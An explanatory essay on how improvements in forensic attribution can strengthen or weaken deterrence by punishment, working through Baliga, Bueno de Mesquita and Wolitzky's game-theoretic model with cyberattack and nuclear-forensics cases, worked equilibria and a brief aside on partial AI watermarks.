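# When Sharper Forensic Attribution Strengthens or Weakens Deterrence

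## How deterrence works when the culprit is uncertain

Deterrence by punishment means preventing a harmful act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. States rely on it against armed attack, and courts rely on it against crime. The threat works only on an actor that expects to be punished if it commits the act and not otherwise, so someone has to work out what happened. Attribution means judging, with some probability, whether a forbidden act took place and who did it. This is nearly automatic for a missile launch. It is much harder for a spill in a river with several factories on its banks, or for a computer intrusion, because the intruder can work through machines in other countries. It is also hard with AI, where a government may want to know who trained a forbidden model or whose system produced a harmful output.

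Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, found that some improvements in evidence about culprits reduce attacks and others increase them. They used a game-theoretic model, in which each actor chooses what is best for them given what the others do. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, took the view in its 2015 cyber strategy that better evidence always deters better, and treated attribution as a fundamental part of deterrence. Baliga and his colleagues had cyberattacks in mind, but little in the model is specific to computers, and they suggest that it also fits insurgency, pollution and a judge facing several suspects.

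### What each side weighs

Here, an attacker is any actor that could commit the forbidden act and would gain from it, whether or not it does so. The defender is the actor that suffers the act and may punish the suspected culprit.

An attacker weighs its gain against the penalty. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gives the example of a hacker who steals the plans for a stealth bomber but loses secrets or infrastructure in the reprisal, and might regret the attack. The attacker's decision depends on how much attacking adds to its risk of punishment, since a defender may mistake an accident for an attack and punish an actor that did nothing. Suppose the risk is 20% for an actor that does nothing and 50% for one that attacks. Attacking adds 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 30% of the penalty.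 Raising the 20% weakens deterrence as much as lowering the 50% by the same amount, because an actor that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

The defender wants to punish the guilty and spare the innocent. According to Baliga and colleagues, punishing the right party may interrupt an attack in progress, build a reputation that discourages later ones, or satisfy a desire for revenge. Punishing the wrong party harms the defender, mainly because that party may retaliate. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) opens with an invented case in which Iranian operatives steal fighter-jet plans from an American contractor through a Chinese server, using North Korean coding techniques. Washington blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week. China then blacks out the American capital during a heat wave,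 and the exchange ends with a missile strike that kills two dozen Chinese coders.

In the model, the defender also prefers no attack to one it punishes successfully, because punishment recovers only part of the loss.

### Three ways to be wrong

Baliga and colleagues separate three errors that the word "attribution" tends to lump together, and they give a real incident for each.

Misidentification occurs when a victim detects an attack but the signs point to the wrong actor. In February 1998 intruders broke into at least eleven unclassified US Defense Department systems, just as Washington was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf to back up weapons inspections in Iraq. Part of the trail ran through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the only gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified US government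 records. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky write in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that the Pentagon's investigation, Solar Sunrise, first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and that the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The working version (2019) adds that the team found a room full of servers the intruders had used as relays. After three weeks investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel who guided them. Agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, and an FBI memo in the National Security Archive records that both confessed. The declassified files suggest a less settled judgement about Iraq than the article does. Officials worried about the timing and asked whether Baghdad was responsible, but the files quoted by the Archive contain no firm finding that it was.

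A detection failure is an attack that leaves no sign the defender notices. The standard case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. These explanations were plausible because the centrifuges often broke anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis based on reverse engineering of the code, notes that control-room screens marked every isolated centrifuge with a grey dot and that operators had grown used to seeing them. Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's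 First Digital Weapon*, writes that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984, to 3,936, in five months of 2009, and that the technicians had no idea why. A Belarusian security firm discovered the worm only in 2010, when it investigated some computers in Iran that kept crashing. How much damage the worm did remains unclear. Langner cautions that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the troubles of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

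A false alarm is a sign of an attack when none took place. In August 2018 two technology companies warned the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, about a live website that imitated the login page of its voter database. The committee called in federal law enforcement, but the site belonged to a contractor that Michigan Democrats had hired to test the party's security. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) quotes the committee's security chief as calling it "an unauthorized test, not an attack". Baliga and colleagues describe the episode as an apparent Russian attempt, but Barrow mentions Russia only as the culprit of 2016.

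That false alarm was cleared up within days, but not all of them are. The working version of the article used a different example, a worm that reached American war-planning material in 2008. The leading theory was that a foreign intelligence agency, probably Russia's, was responsible, but some observers thought the worm was so crude that it could have got in by accident. Ten years later, the working version could still describe it only as a possible false alarm.

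### The order of moves

The model turns all this into a short sequence.

1. With some probability, one of the potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. Chance decides which one. That attacker knows how much it would gain and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The defender receives a signal, meaning all the evidence it has after the event, treated as one observation: which systems the intruder went for, where the servers stood, the language and style of the code. One possible signal is "business as usual".
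3. The defender decides whether to punish, and whom.

Each type of event produces each signal with a known probability. An attack by a careless actor may nearly always leave a trace that points to that actor, while an attack by a skilled one may produce the signal "business as usual" half the time. Suspicious signals can also appear when nobody has attacked, causing false alarms.

The defender chooses its response after an attack, once it has seen the evidence. It has no commitment, meaning that it cannot bind itself in advance to a rule of punishment that it may later want to break. Attackers foresee that it will do whatever suits it best at that point, so a threat it would not want to carry out does not deter them. They also know how likely an attack is to leave each possible signal, though not which signal a particular attack will leave.

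### From signal to suspicion

Suspicion is the probability the defender gives to one actor's guilt once it has seen the signal. It depends on the traces of the attack and also on how active the defender already believed each suspect to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

suspicion of A = (chance that A attacked and the signal appeared) ÷ (chance that the signal appeared at all)

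The numerator is the prior chance that A attacked, multiplied by the probability that an attack by A produces this signal. The denominator is the sum of the same product for every suspect, plus the chance that nobody attacked and the signal appeared anyway. The prior chance depends on A's attack probability, which is how often A attacks when it has the opportunity.

The prior can outweigh the forensic evidence. Suppose a certain coding style is twice as likely in an attack by A as in an attack by B, but B attacks three times as often as A. If we ignore false alarms, the odds are then three to two, or 60%, that B launched an attack in that style, even though the style itself is evidence for A.

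The defender then decides whether to punish. It gains y from punishing the guilty party. Punishing an innocent party carries an extra cost, which the model sets at 1, so the defender is left with y − 1, a loss. If suspicion is β, the average payoff from punishing is β × y + (1 − β) × (y − 1), which simplifies to β − (1 − y). The defender therefore prefers to punish when suspicion exceeds 1 − y, its punishment threshold. If punishing the guilty is worth a quarter of the extra cost of a mistake, the threshold is 75%. If it is worth half, the threshold is 50%.

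In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks in the Titan Rain intrusions. Experts suspected the Chinese government but could not rule out independent Chinese hackers or another state posing as China. The US did not retaliate, which Baliga attributes to this uncertainty.

### The smallest game

The first half of an example in the 2020 article strips the model down to one attacker, which always has an opportunity. Baliga and colleagues tell it as a story about North Korea and the United States, with an intrusion that seems to come from North Korean servers as the alarm. The numbers are these:

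- The attacker's gain from an attack is one third of the penalty.
- An attack raises the alarm 75% of the time.
- When there is no attack, the alarm goes off 25% of the time.
- The defender punishes if guilt is at least as likely as not, so its threshold is one half. Without an alarm it does not punish.

The alarm here is what the following sections will call an ambiguous alarm, a signal that suggests an attack but could have another cause.

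Suppose the defender punished every alarm. The attacker would face punishment 75% of the time if it attacked and 25% of the time if it did not. The added risk of 50 points is larger than its gain of a third, so it would never attack. But then every alarm would be false, and the defender would not want to punish any of them. If the defender instead ignored every alarm, the attacker would always attack, every alarm would be genuine, and the defender would want to punish them all. Any fixed choice by one side leads the other to respond in a way that gives the first side a reason to change. The game settles only when each side mixes its two choices in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

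The defender's indifference fixes the attack probability, p. An attack and an alarm occur together with probability 0.75p, and an alarm without an attack occurs with probability 0.25(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives

suspicion after an alarm = 0.75p ÷ (0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)) = 3p ÷ (1 + 2p)

The defender is indifferent between punishing and not punishing when this probability equals one half, so 6p = 1 + 2p and p = 1/4. If attacks were more frequent, the attacker would probably be guilty whenever an alarm sounded, so the defender would punish after every alarm and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. If attacks were less frequent, the defender would never punish, and the attacker would attack more often.

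The defender punishes a share r of alarms, and r must leave the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Attacking raises the risk of punishment from 0.25r to 0.75r, an increase of 0.5r. This increase must equal the gain from attacking, one third, so r = 2/3.

Over 400 opportunities, worked out from those two results, the game looks like this:

| | Alarm, punishment | Alarm, no punishment | No alarm | Total |
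|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| No attack | 50 | 25 | 225 | 300 |

A potential attacker is punished half the time if it strikes and one time in six if it refrains. Striking therefore raises its expected punishment by one third of the penalty, which exactly equals its gain from striking. Half of all punishments fall on a potential attacker that did nothing on that occasion, as a threshold of one half allows.

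These proportions don't require any government to act at random. In the full model, the attacker's gain varies from one occasion to the next, and only the attacker knows it. It attacks whenever the gain exceeds a cut-off, but the defender can't see the gain and sees only how often attacks occur. The defender's willingness to punish also varies, and only the defender knows it. Baliga and colleagues also suggest reading the proportions as intensities, so that the defender answers every alarm with two thirds of the full penalty.

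The rule against punishing without an alarm affects the result, even though only 25 of the table's 250 occasions with no alarm hide an attack, a suspicion of 10%. By a calculation that is not in the article, the same numbers without the rule allow a second equilibrium, in which the attacker attacks three times out of four and the defender punishes every alarm and a third of the occasions when it noticed nothing. Baliga and colleagues exclude such outcomes by assuming that "business as usual" never looks suspicious enough to act on.

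### A formula for the attack probability

Baliga and colleagues solve the game only for these numbers, but the same steps give a general formula. With a threshold of one half, the defender is indifferent when genuine alarms and false alarms are equally common. Genuine alarms occur with probability p times the detection rate, and false ones with probability (1 − p) times the false-alarm rate. Setting the two equal gives

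attack probability = false-alarm rate ÷ (false-alarm rate + detection rate)

With the numbers above, this is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%. For a threshold t other than one half, the formula multiplies the false-alarm rate by t and the detection rate by 1 − t wherever they appear. With the same evidence, a defender that requires 75% certainty faces attacks on half of all opportunities instead of a quarter.

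The formula holds only when the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is greater than the attacker's gain divided by the penalty. Below that threshold, the attacker always attacks, even if every alarm is certain to bring punishment.

The formula for the attack probability does not include the attacker's gain. If the gain rose from a third of the penalty to two fifths, the defender would punish 80% of alarms instead of 67%, and the attack probability would stay at 25%. This happens because the attack probability has to keep the defender indifferent between punishing an alarm and ignoring it, and that choice depends on how reliable the alarm is. The result assumes that both sides know the gain exactly. In the full model, where gains vary and are private, Baliga and colleagues show that an attacker with more to gain attacks more often.

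The formula contains two properties of the evidence, the share of real attacks that set off the alarm and the rate of false alarms. "Sharper" attribution could mean raising the first or lowering the second. It could also leave both rates unchanged but separate cases that used to look alike, by finding in some of them a marker that appears only if one particular actor attacked. With several suspects, it could mean, for example, blaming the wrong one less often, or detecting attacks that used to go unnoticed without identifying the attacker. Baliga and colleagues object that arguments for better attribution typically do not distinguish between such changes, although some changes lower the probability of attack and others raise it.

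## The case that better attribution strengthens deterrence

The standard argument for better attribution is that it raises the expected penalty for an attack. An attacker compares its gain with that expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance that the defender correctly blames it. Suppose a reprisal would do 100 units of harm to the attacker. If the defender names the right culprit one time in ten, the expected penalty is 10, and the attacker goes ahead with any attack worth more than that. If better forensics raise the chance to six in ten, the same reprisal deters every attack worth less than 60.

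Better attribution is appealing largely because it could strengthen deterrence without harsher threats. Few governments would answer the theft of some documents with an air strike, so the penalty is limited, but the chance of blaming the right attacker can still rise. Baliga and colleagues cite six works from 2010 to 2017 for this argument and accept it within limits. They also grant that if attackers' behaviour stayed fixed, extra information could only make punishment more accurate. If every attack could be traced to its author with certainty, an actor would face punishment only when it attacked, which would deter anyone whose gain was smaller than the penalty. The dispute is about whether every improvement short of certainty also strengthens deterrence.

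### What US officials have claimed

William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, observed in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Two years later Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, warned potential aggressors that the United States "has the capacity to locate them and to hold them accountable". In its 2015 cyber strategy, the Defense Department reported significant investment in intelligence capabilities that "reduce the anonymity of state and non-state actor activity in cyberspace". Baliga and colleagues quote all three. Panetta presumably meant the announcement itself to deter attackers, since they can respond only to the tracing ability they believe the defender has.

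Official emphasis has since moved towards the penalty. The current strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released by the White House on 6 March, pledges to use every instrument of national power against adversaries to "raise the costs for their aggression". It also pledges to "create real risk for adversaries who seek to harm us", according to *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026). Three days after its release, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promised that anyone who harms American interests "will face an American consequence", online as elsewhere, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against 'Foreign Adversaries'* (2026).

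Under the Trump administration's new cyber strategy, the government may not always be the one that works out who deserves punishment. The administration wants to give companies incentives to find and disrupt hostile networks. *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists open questions about this plan, including how targets will be identified and approved. National cyber director Cairncross was still defending the idea on 30 September, saying that letting businesses help deter cybercrime will benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). A company that disrupts the wrong network punishes an actor that did nothing, which weakens deterrence just as letting a culprit escape does.

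Analysts outside government still recommend making punishment both more likely and more severe. In *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Siebens, Pytlak and Scoggin (2025) write that would-be offenders must expect to be caught and punished, and that the punishment must outweigh what they hope to gain. They recommend shared standards of evidence and transparent attribution practices. In *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report of September 2026, Ferren, Segal and Doshi want the United States to build shared visibility into Chinese hacking campaigns and to impose costs on them.

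### Tracing a bomb to its source

In nuclear policy the reasoning goes back at least to the 1960s, when American analysts worried that communists backed by Beijing might smuggle a nuclear device into the United States and set it off. They concluded that China was unlikely to try, because the United States would respond with a devastating nuclear attack, as Leah (2013) recounts in *Article Review 25*, a scholarly review of later work on the subject. After September 2001 the worry was that a hostile state might secretly give a terrorist group a weapon, or the fissile material for one, to destroy an enemy's city anonymously.

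Nuclear forensics is meant to remove the anonymity. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes the explosion possible, contains several isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ slightly in mass. Their proportions depend on the mine, reactor or enrichment plant that the material came from. After an explosion, a laboratory would measure those proportions in the debris and look for a match in a library of samples of known origin. With a match, the government would know which state to hold responsible. The threat has to be public beforehand to deter. In early 2006 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that leaders who used terrorist methods against France, or considered using weapons of mass destruction, would face a "firm and appropriate response", which might be conventional or "of a different kind".

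The best-known evidence that such a threat would work comes from the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*. A leader who did not fear retaliation could launch the weapon directly, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if the sponsor is likely to stay anonymous. Their argument therefore depends on how likely anonymity is.

Because there has been no nuclear terrorism, Lieber and Press studied conventional attacks. They measured how often attacks were traced to a perpetrator, using a decade of incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, which an academic consortium compiled. Overall, 40 to 45% were traced, depending on the coding, and the share rose with the death toll. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives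 40% for attacks with up to four deaths and 73% for those with more than a hundred. For attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally, the share was 97%, or 36 of 37, according to *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), their summary for a political science blog.

Thirty-seven cases is a small sample, and even if we treat them as random, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to almost 100%. A bigger doubt is whether the record applies to a state that wants to stay hidden, since it would look for a group that could keep quiet. Terrorist groups often want the credit, and one reader of the blog asked how many of the attributions relied on the group's own admission. Press partly answered this in the same discussion by pointing out that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the organisation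 claimed them. The percentages also leave out mistakes, since an attack blamed on the wrong group counts as attributed until someone corrects the record.

The second step is to identify the state behind the group. According to Lieber and Press, a leader would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group with a long record of competence and of loyalty to the sponsor. Few groups qualify, and most of those have a single sponsor. They found that Pakistan was the only state sponsoring terrorism in 2013 that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior probability that a state supplied the bomb is higher when it is the only plausible supplier, so even modest evidence produces strong suspicion.

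Lieber and Press therefore support the standard view but give nuclear forensics a small part in it. Their September 2013 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, acknowledges gaps in American nuclear forensics and says the programmes may deserve more money. But it credits the 97% attribution rate to phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Lieber and Press also object to officials lamenting the gaps in public, because enemies who hear this may overestimate their chance of staying anonymous. If they are right, a government can weaken deterrence by publicly understating its ability to trace an attack, even if that ability hasn't declined.

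The main objection is that research on deliberate handovers addresses the wrong danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought it fairly obvious that a deliberate handover is very unlikely, because no sane government would give a nuclear weapon to a group it doesn't control. It considered theft much more plausible. The world held roughly 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of it poorly guarded, and a competent group with enough of it could build a crude device. Leah adds that material might come from an individual such as A.Q. Khan, the renegade Pakistani nuclear scientist. In either case, the state hasn't decided to supply the material, so there is no such decision for a threat of punishment to deter.

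Better attribution might still deter carelessness. Leah cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who asked in 2008 whether leaders would guard their weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for stolen ones. If they would, forensic analysis matters more than Lieber and Press allow. When a terrorist group steals uranium from a state that has no ties to it, identifying the group's sponsor doesn't reveal where the uranium came from, but isotopes could still point to the plant that made it.

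Two other objections concern the response after a successful trace. A victim unsure of the sponsor might hesitate. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes Lieber and Press asking in reply whether "lingering doubts about sponsorship" would really hold Israel back if Hezbollah bombed it and Israel suspected that Iran had supplied the weapons. The accused state might also blame a rogue part of its own security forces. Press thought that no leader would stake his country on an enemy accepting that excuse. Both replies assume that the victim would punish a state without being certain of its guilt, which is plausible after a nuclear explosion and much less so after a computer intrusion.

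### Fewer false alarms

A nuclear explosion is hard to miss or mistake for anything else, so the only open question is who was behind it. Most other attacks are more ambiguous, and for those, multiplying the penalty by the chance of correct blame leaves out false alarms. Baliga and colleagues include false alarms and prove two results that favour the standard view for any number of attackers.

The first concerns false alarms. Suppose that real attacks leave the same signs as before, but suspicious signals become rarer when nobody has attacked. Then no attacker attacks more often than before. There are two reasons:

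- Each alarm is now more likely to be genuine, so the defender is more willing to punish it.
- An actor that holds back is less likely to set off an alarm, so attacking adds more to its risk of punishment.

In the smallest game from the previous section, the attacker attacks on 25% of its opportunities. Now halve the false-alarm rate, from 25% to 12.5%. If the attacker carried on as before, an alarm would mean guilt with a probability of two thirds instead of one half, and the defender would punish every one. Attacking would then add 62.5 percentage points to the risk of punishment, far more than the gain of one third of the penalty could justify. The attacker pulls back until an alarm again means even odds, which happens when it attacks on one opportunity in seven, or about 14%. (These figures, like those in the table below, follow from the formula for the attack probability and are not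 in the article.)

Baliga and colleagues add that the defender will punish each alarm at least as often as before, but their proof holds attack probabilities fixed. The result can fail once the attacker adjusts, and in this game the share of alarms that the defender punishes falls from 67% to 53%. A better alarm distinguishes more sharply between attacking and holding back, so less punishment is enough.

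False alarms can be reduced without forensics. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the Democratic National Committee. If procedures made authorised security tests there harder to mistake for intrusions, Washington would be readier to respond to apparent attacks on the committee's servers, which would help deter Russia. By the same reasoning, Iran could have made sabotage of its enrichment plant easier to notice by running more reliable centrifuges.

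### More attacks detected

The second result concerns detection, meaning noticing that an attack took place, whoever did it. For this result, Baliga and colleagues assume that detection is independent of identification. This means that all attacks have the same chance of being noticed, and that better detection doesn't change the quality of the clues to who carried out a detected attack. Suppose a company starts to keep its server logs for a year instead of a month. The condition holds if the company then finds more intrusions of every kind, in the same proportions and with the same sort of clues. It fails if the longer logs mostly reveal intrusions by the people who are best at hiding who they are.

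When the condition holds, better detection lowers every attacker's attack probability. To see why, write Bayes' rule with the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separated out:

suspicion of A after a given clue = (detection rate × a) ÷ (detection rate × b + false-alarm rate × c)

Here a is the chance that A attacked, times the chance that a noticed attack by A leaves this clue. The term b is the sum of the same product over all suspects, A included. The term c is the chance that nobody attacked, times the chance that a false alarm contains this clue. Dividing the top and bottom by the detection rate gives

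suspicion of A = a ÷ (b + c × false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate)

Because the detection and false-alarm rates now appear only as a ratio, doubling the detection rate has the same effect on the defender's suspicion as halving the false-alarm rate. Either change makes a given alarm less likely to be false, but neither affects how the remaining suspicion is divided among the suspects. Detection that also identifies the culprit doesn't need the independence condition.

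In the smallest game, the attack probability is 1 ÷ (1 + r), where r is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The table compares some improvements, and its last column counts punishments of a potential attacker that had not attacked on that occasion.

| Evidence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio | Attack probability | Alarms punished | Mistaken punishments per 400 opportunities |
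|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 25% | 3 | 25% | 67% | 50 |
| Better detection | 87.5% | 25% | 3.5 | 22% | 53% | 41 |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 25% | 4 | 20% | 44% | 36 |
| Half the false alarms | 75% | 12.5% | 6 | 14% | 53% | 23 |

Raising the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points removes as much error as lowering the false-alarm rate by 12.5 points, but lowering the false-alarm rate reduces attacks by almost four times as much. The probability of attack depends on the ratio of the two rates, and 12.5 points is half of the original 25% false-alarm rate but only a sixth of the original 75% detection rate. Because detection cannot exceed 100%, a defender with a 25% false-alarm rate faces attacks on at least 20% of opportunities. If false alarms fell to zero, which is possible in principle, the probability of attack would also fall to zero. Reducing false alarms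 also works better than improving detection for a more cautious defender. If the defender requires 75% certainty, better detection lowers attacks from 50% of opportunities to 46%, while halving the false-alarm rate lowers them to 33%.

So the usual argument is right about the direction of both changes, but it covers only the chance of catching the guilty, which in this example has the smaller effect on deterrence.

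The attacker's risk depends on the levels of the two rates as well as their ratio. If detection drops to 60% and false alarms to 20%, the ratio is still 3 and the attack probability is still 25%, but the defender has to punish 83% of alarms to keep it there. At 45% and 15% the ratio is also 3, but the gap between the two rates is smaller than the attacker's gain, so the formula no longer holds and the attacker attacks every time.

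## The case that more certain evidence can weaken deterrence

Fewer false alarms and better detection both make an alarm more reliable. Another kind of improvement leaves the number of alarms unchanged, so the defender notices as many attacks as before, but makes the defender certain about some of them. Baliga and colleagues show that this can make an attack more likely, even when there is only one suspect. Bueno de Mesquita repeated the warning in March 2019 in a speaker series linked to US Strategic Command. According to NSI's summary (2019), he argued that better attribution can make attackers more aggressive and that "chasing too much certainty can become problematic".

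### The missing snippet

Suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. The snippet is a certain marker, meaning evidence that appears only if one particular actor attacked. When an intrusion contains it, the United States knows North Korea is responsible and punishes it.

The discovery weakens deterrence through the intrusions that don't contain the snippet. Before the discovery, an intrusion from North Korean servers was suspicious enough for the United States to punish at least some of the time. Now analysts can reason that a genuine North Korean attack might well have contained the snippet, so its absence is evidence of innocence. The United States becomes less willing to punish these intrusions, which gives North Korea more reason to attack.

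The marker doesn't need to be common for this effect to occur. In Baliga and colleagues' story, the analysts think they would "probably" have seen the snippet in a real attack, but in the accompanying numerical example, only one in three of the attacks the analysts notice contains a snippet they can find. Any marker that appears in some guilty cases and no innocent ones lowers suspicion in the cases without it. Even a small drop matters because the attacker in this game attacks just often enough to keep suspicion exactly at the punishment threshold.

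### From 25% to 33%

The example uses the smallest game from the first section, with the same gain (a third of the penalty) and punishment threshold (one half). The defender still notices 75% of attacks, but a quarter of all attacks now carry the marker.

| What the defender sees | After an attack, before the discovery | After an attack, since the discovery | When there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
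| Nothing unusual | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Ambiguous alarm | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Certain marker | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Suppose first that North Korea still attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. Out of 400 opportunities, it attacks on 100, which produce 25 markers and 50 ambiguous alarms. The other 300 produce 75 false alarms. Of the 125 ambiguous alarms, 50 come from real attacks, so suspicion after one is 40%, and the defender ignores them all. The defender then punishes an attack only when it carries the marker, which happens 25% of the time. That is less than the gain of one third, so North Korea would attack more often, and the old balance no longer holds.

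In the new equilibrium the defender must again be indifferent about punishing an ambiguous alarm:

suspicion after an ambiguous alarm = 0.5p ÷ (0.5p + 0.25(1 − p)) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

This equals one half when 4p = 1 + p, so the attack probability p is 1/3.

The attacker must be indifferent too. An attack raises the chance of an ambiguous alarm from 25% to 50%, and the defender punishes a share r of those alarms. It also carries the marker 25% of the time, and the defender always punishes that. The added risk must equal the gain:

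0.25r + 0.25 = 1/3, so r = 1/3

The attack probability has risen from 25% to 33%, and the defender now punishes a third of ambiguous alarms instead of two thirds.

The defender was already punishing two thirds of the attacks that now carry the marker, so making that punishment certain adds only about 8 percentage points to the overall chance that an attack leads to punishment. Halving the punishment rate for the other noticed attacks takes away about 17 points. The chance therefore falls from 50% to 42%.

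Punishment has nevertheless become more accurate. By a calculation from the same numbers, mistaken punishments fall from 50 to 22 per 400 opportunities, and from 50% to 29% of all punishments. A government that judged its new forensics by how often it punished the right party would call them a success even though attacks rose by a third. North Korea also benefits, because it is now punished on 8% of the occasions when it holds back, down from 17%.

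### A half-built capability

Baliga and colleagues work out only the case in which a quarter of attacks carry the marker. The same two conditions give the result for any share, although this extension is not in the article. Let q be the share of all attacks that carry the marker. Then a share 0.75 − q of attacks sets off only the ambiguous alarm, and the conditions become

attack probability = 1 ÷ (4(1 − q))

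share of ambiguous alarms punished = (1/3 − q) ÷ (1/2 − q)

Both hold while q is below one third.

| Attacks that carry the marker | Attack probability | Ambiguous alarms punished | Mistaken punishments per 400 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 67% | 50 |
| 10% | 28% | 58% | 42 |
| 20% | 31% | 44% | 31 |
| 25% | 33% | 33% | 22 |
| 30% | 36% | 17% | 11 |
| Just under a third | 37.5% | Almost none | Almost none |
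| More than a third | 0% | None | 0 |

If the risk of leaving the marker is above one third, it outweighs the gain from attacking. North Korea then stops attacking, so every ambiguous alarm is false and the defender can safely ignore them all.

So a partly built capability can be worse than none, although a finished one is best. A government that funded its forensics in stages would see attacks rise after each early stage, and it might cancel the programme just before it began to work. If it had reason to think its analysts would never find the marker in more than a third of attacks, it would do better not to look.

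The forensic capability needed depends on the attacker. In this game, the marker must appear in a share of attacks larger than the gain divided by the penalty. If the gain is a tenth of the penalty, the marker must appear in just over 10% of attacks, and the attack probability never exceeds 28% before that point. If the gain is 45% of the penalty, the marker must appear in just over 45% of attacks, and the attack probability climbs to 45% before that point. Partial forensics are therefore most dangerous when the gain from attacking is large or the penalty is small.

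The sudden drop to zero depends on assuming that everyone knows the exact gain, but the rise before it does not. Suppose instead that the gain varies from one occasion to the next and is equally likely to be anything between zero and half the penalty. By the same method, the attack probability rises exactly as in the table until about 32% of attacks carry the marker, when it peaks at 37%. It then declines steadily, returning to 25% when 37.5% of attacks carry the marker and reaching zero at 50%.

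A watermark is a hidden mark that a provider puts in AI output to recognise it later. If the mark survives in only some of the output, it works like the snippet.

### Which cases the new evidence settles

The snippet weakens deterrence because it removes some genuine attacks from the ambiguous alarms but no false alarms. Evidence that identifies false alarms has the opposite effect, as the previous section showed. If analysts could recognise a third of the false alarms for certain, the attack probability would fall to 18%, whereas proof of guilt in a third of the genuine alarms raises it to 33%.

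The effect also depends on whether the defender would have noticed the marked attacks anyway. Suppose the snippet turned up only in the 25% of attacks that used to leave no sign. The ambiguous alarm would then be as reliable as before. The attack probability would stay at 25%, and the defender would have to punish only one ambiguous alarm in six, instead of two in three, to keep it there. Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that exposing attacks that used to go unnoticed never raises anyone's attack probability, provided the new signs never lead the defender to punish the wrong actor.

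In this game, a forensic tool that clears innocent suspects or uncovers hidden attacks is safe for a defender to buy. A tool that adds proof in cases where the defender would often have punished anyway is risky unless it works most of the time.

### What "more informative" means

The new evidence is more informative than the old by a strict statistical standard, which David Blackwell defined in 1951. Under his definition, one body of evidence is more informative than another if anyone who has the first could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling part of it. The United States could reproduce its old evidence at any time by ignoring the snippet.

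Blackwell also proved that more informative evidence is at least as useful for any decision, whatever the decision-maker wants to achieve. Baliga and colleagues don't contradict him, because his theorem is about decisions in a world that doesn't react to what the decision-maker knows. A better weather forecast doesn't make it rain more often, but an attacker does react to what the defender knows. The United States could avoid the loss by ignoring the snippet, but once it sees an intrusion without one, it no longer wants to punish as often as before. A defender capable of commitment could avoid the loss, as the section on the assumptions behind the backfire discusses.

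As far as Baliga and colleagues know, nobody had previously shown that such an improvement can hurt the defender in an inspection game. In these games, an inspector sees imperfect evidence about whether someone has broken a rule and decides whether to raise the alarm.

Clearing a third of the false alarms also counts as an improvement under Blackwell's ranking, so a defender can't use that ranking to predict whether better evidence will deter. Baliga and colleagues instead test how the chance of punishment changes with suspicion. New evidence splits one level of suspicion into a higher and a lower one with the same average. In the example, if the attack probability stayed at 25%, the old alarm's 50% would split into 100% for the 25 marked cases and 40% for the other 125. If the chance of punishment is already high, it can rise only a little at the upper level but fall a lot at the lower one.

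They state that, in general, extra information weakens deterrence where the chance of punishment is a concave function of suspicion, meaning that each added point of suspicion raises that chance by less than the one before. This is typical near certainty, where the defender already punishes almost always, and they conclude that pursuing too much certainty is "usually a mistake".

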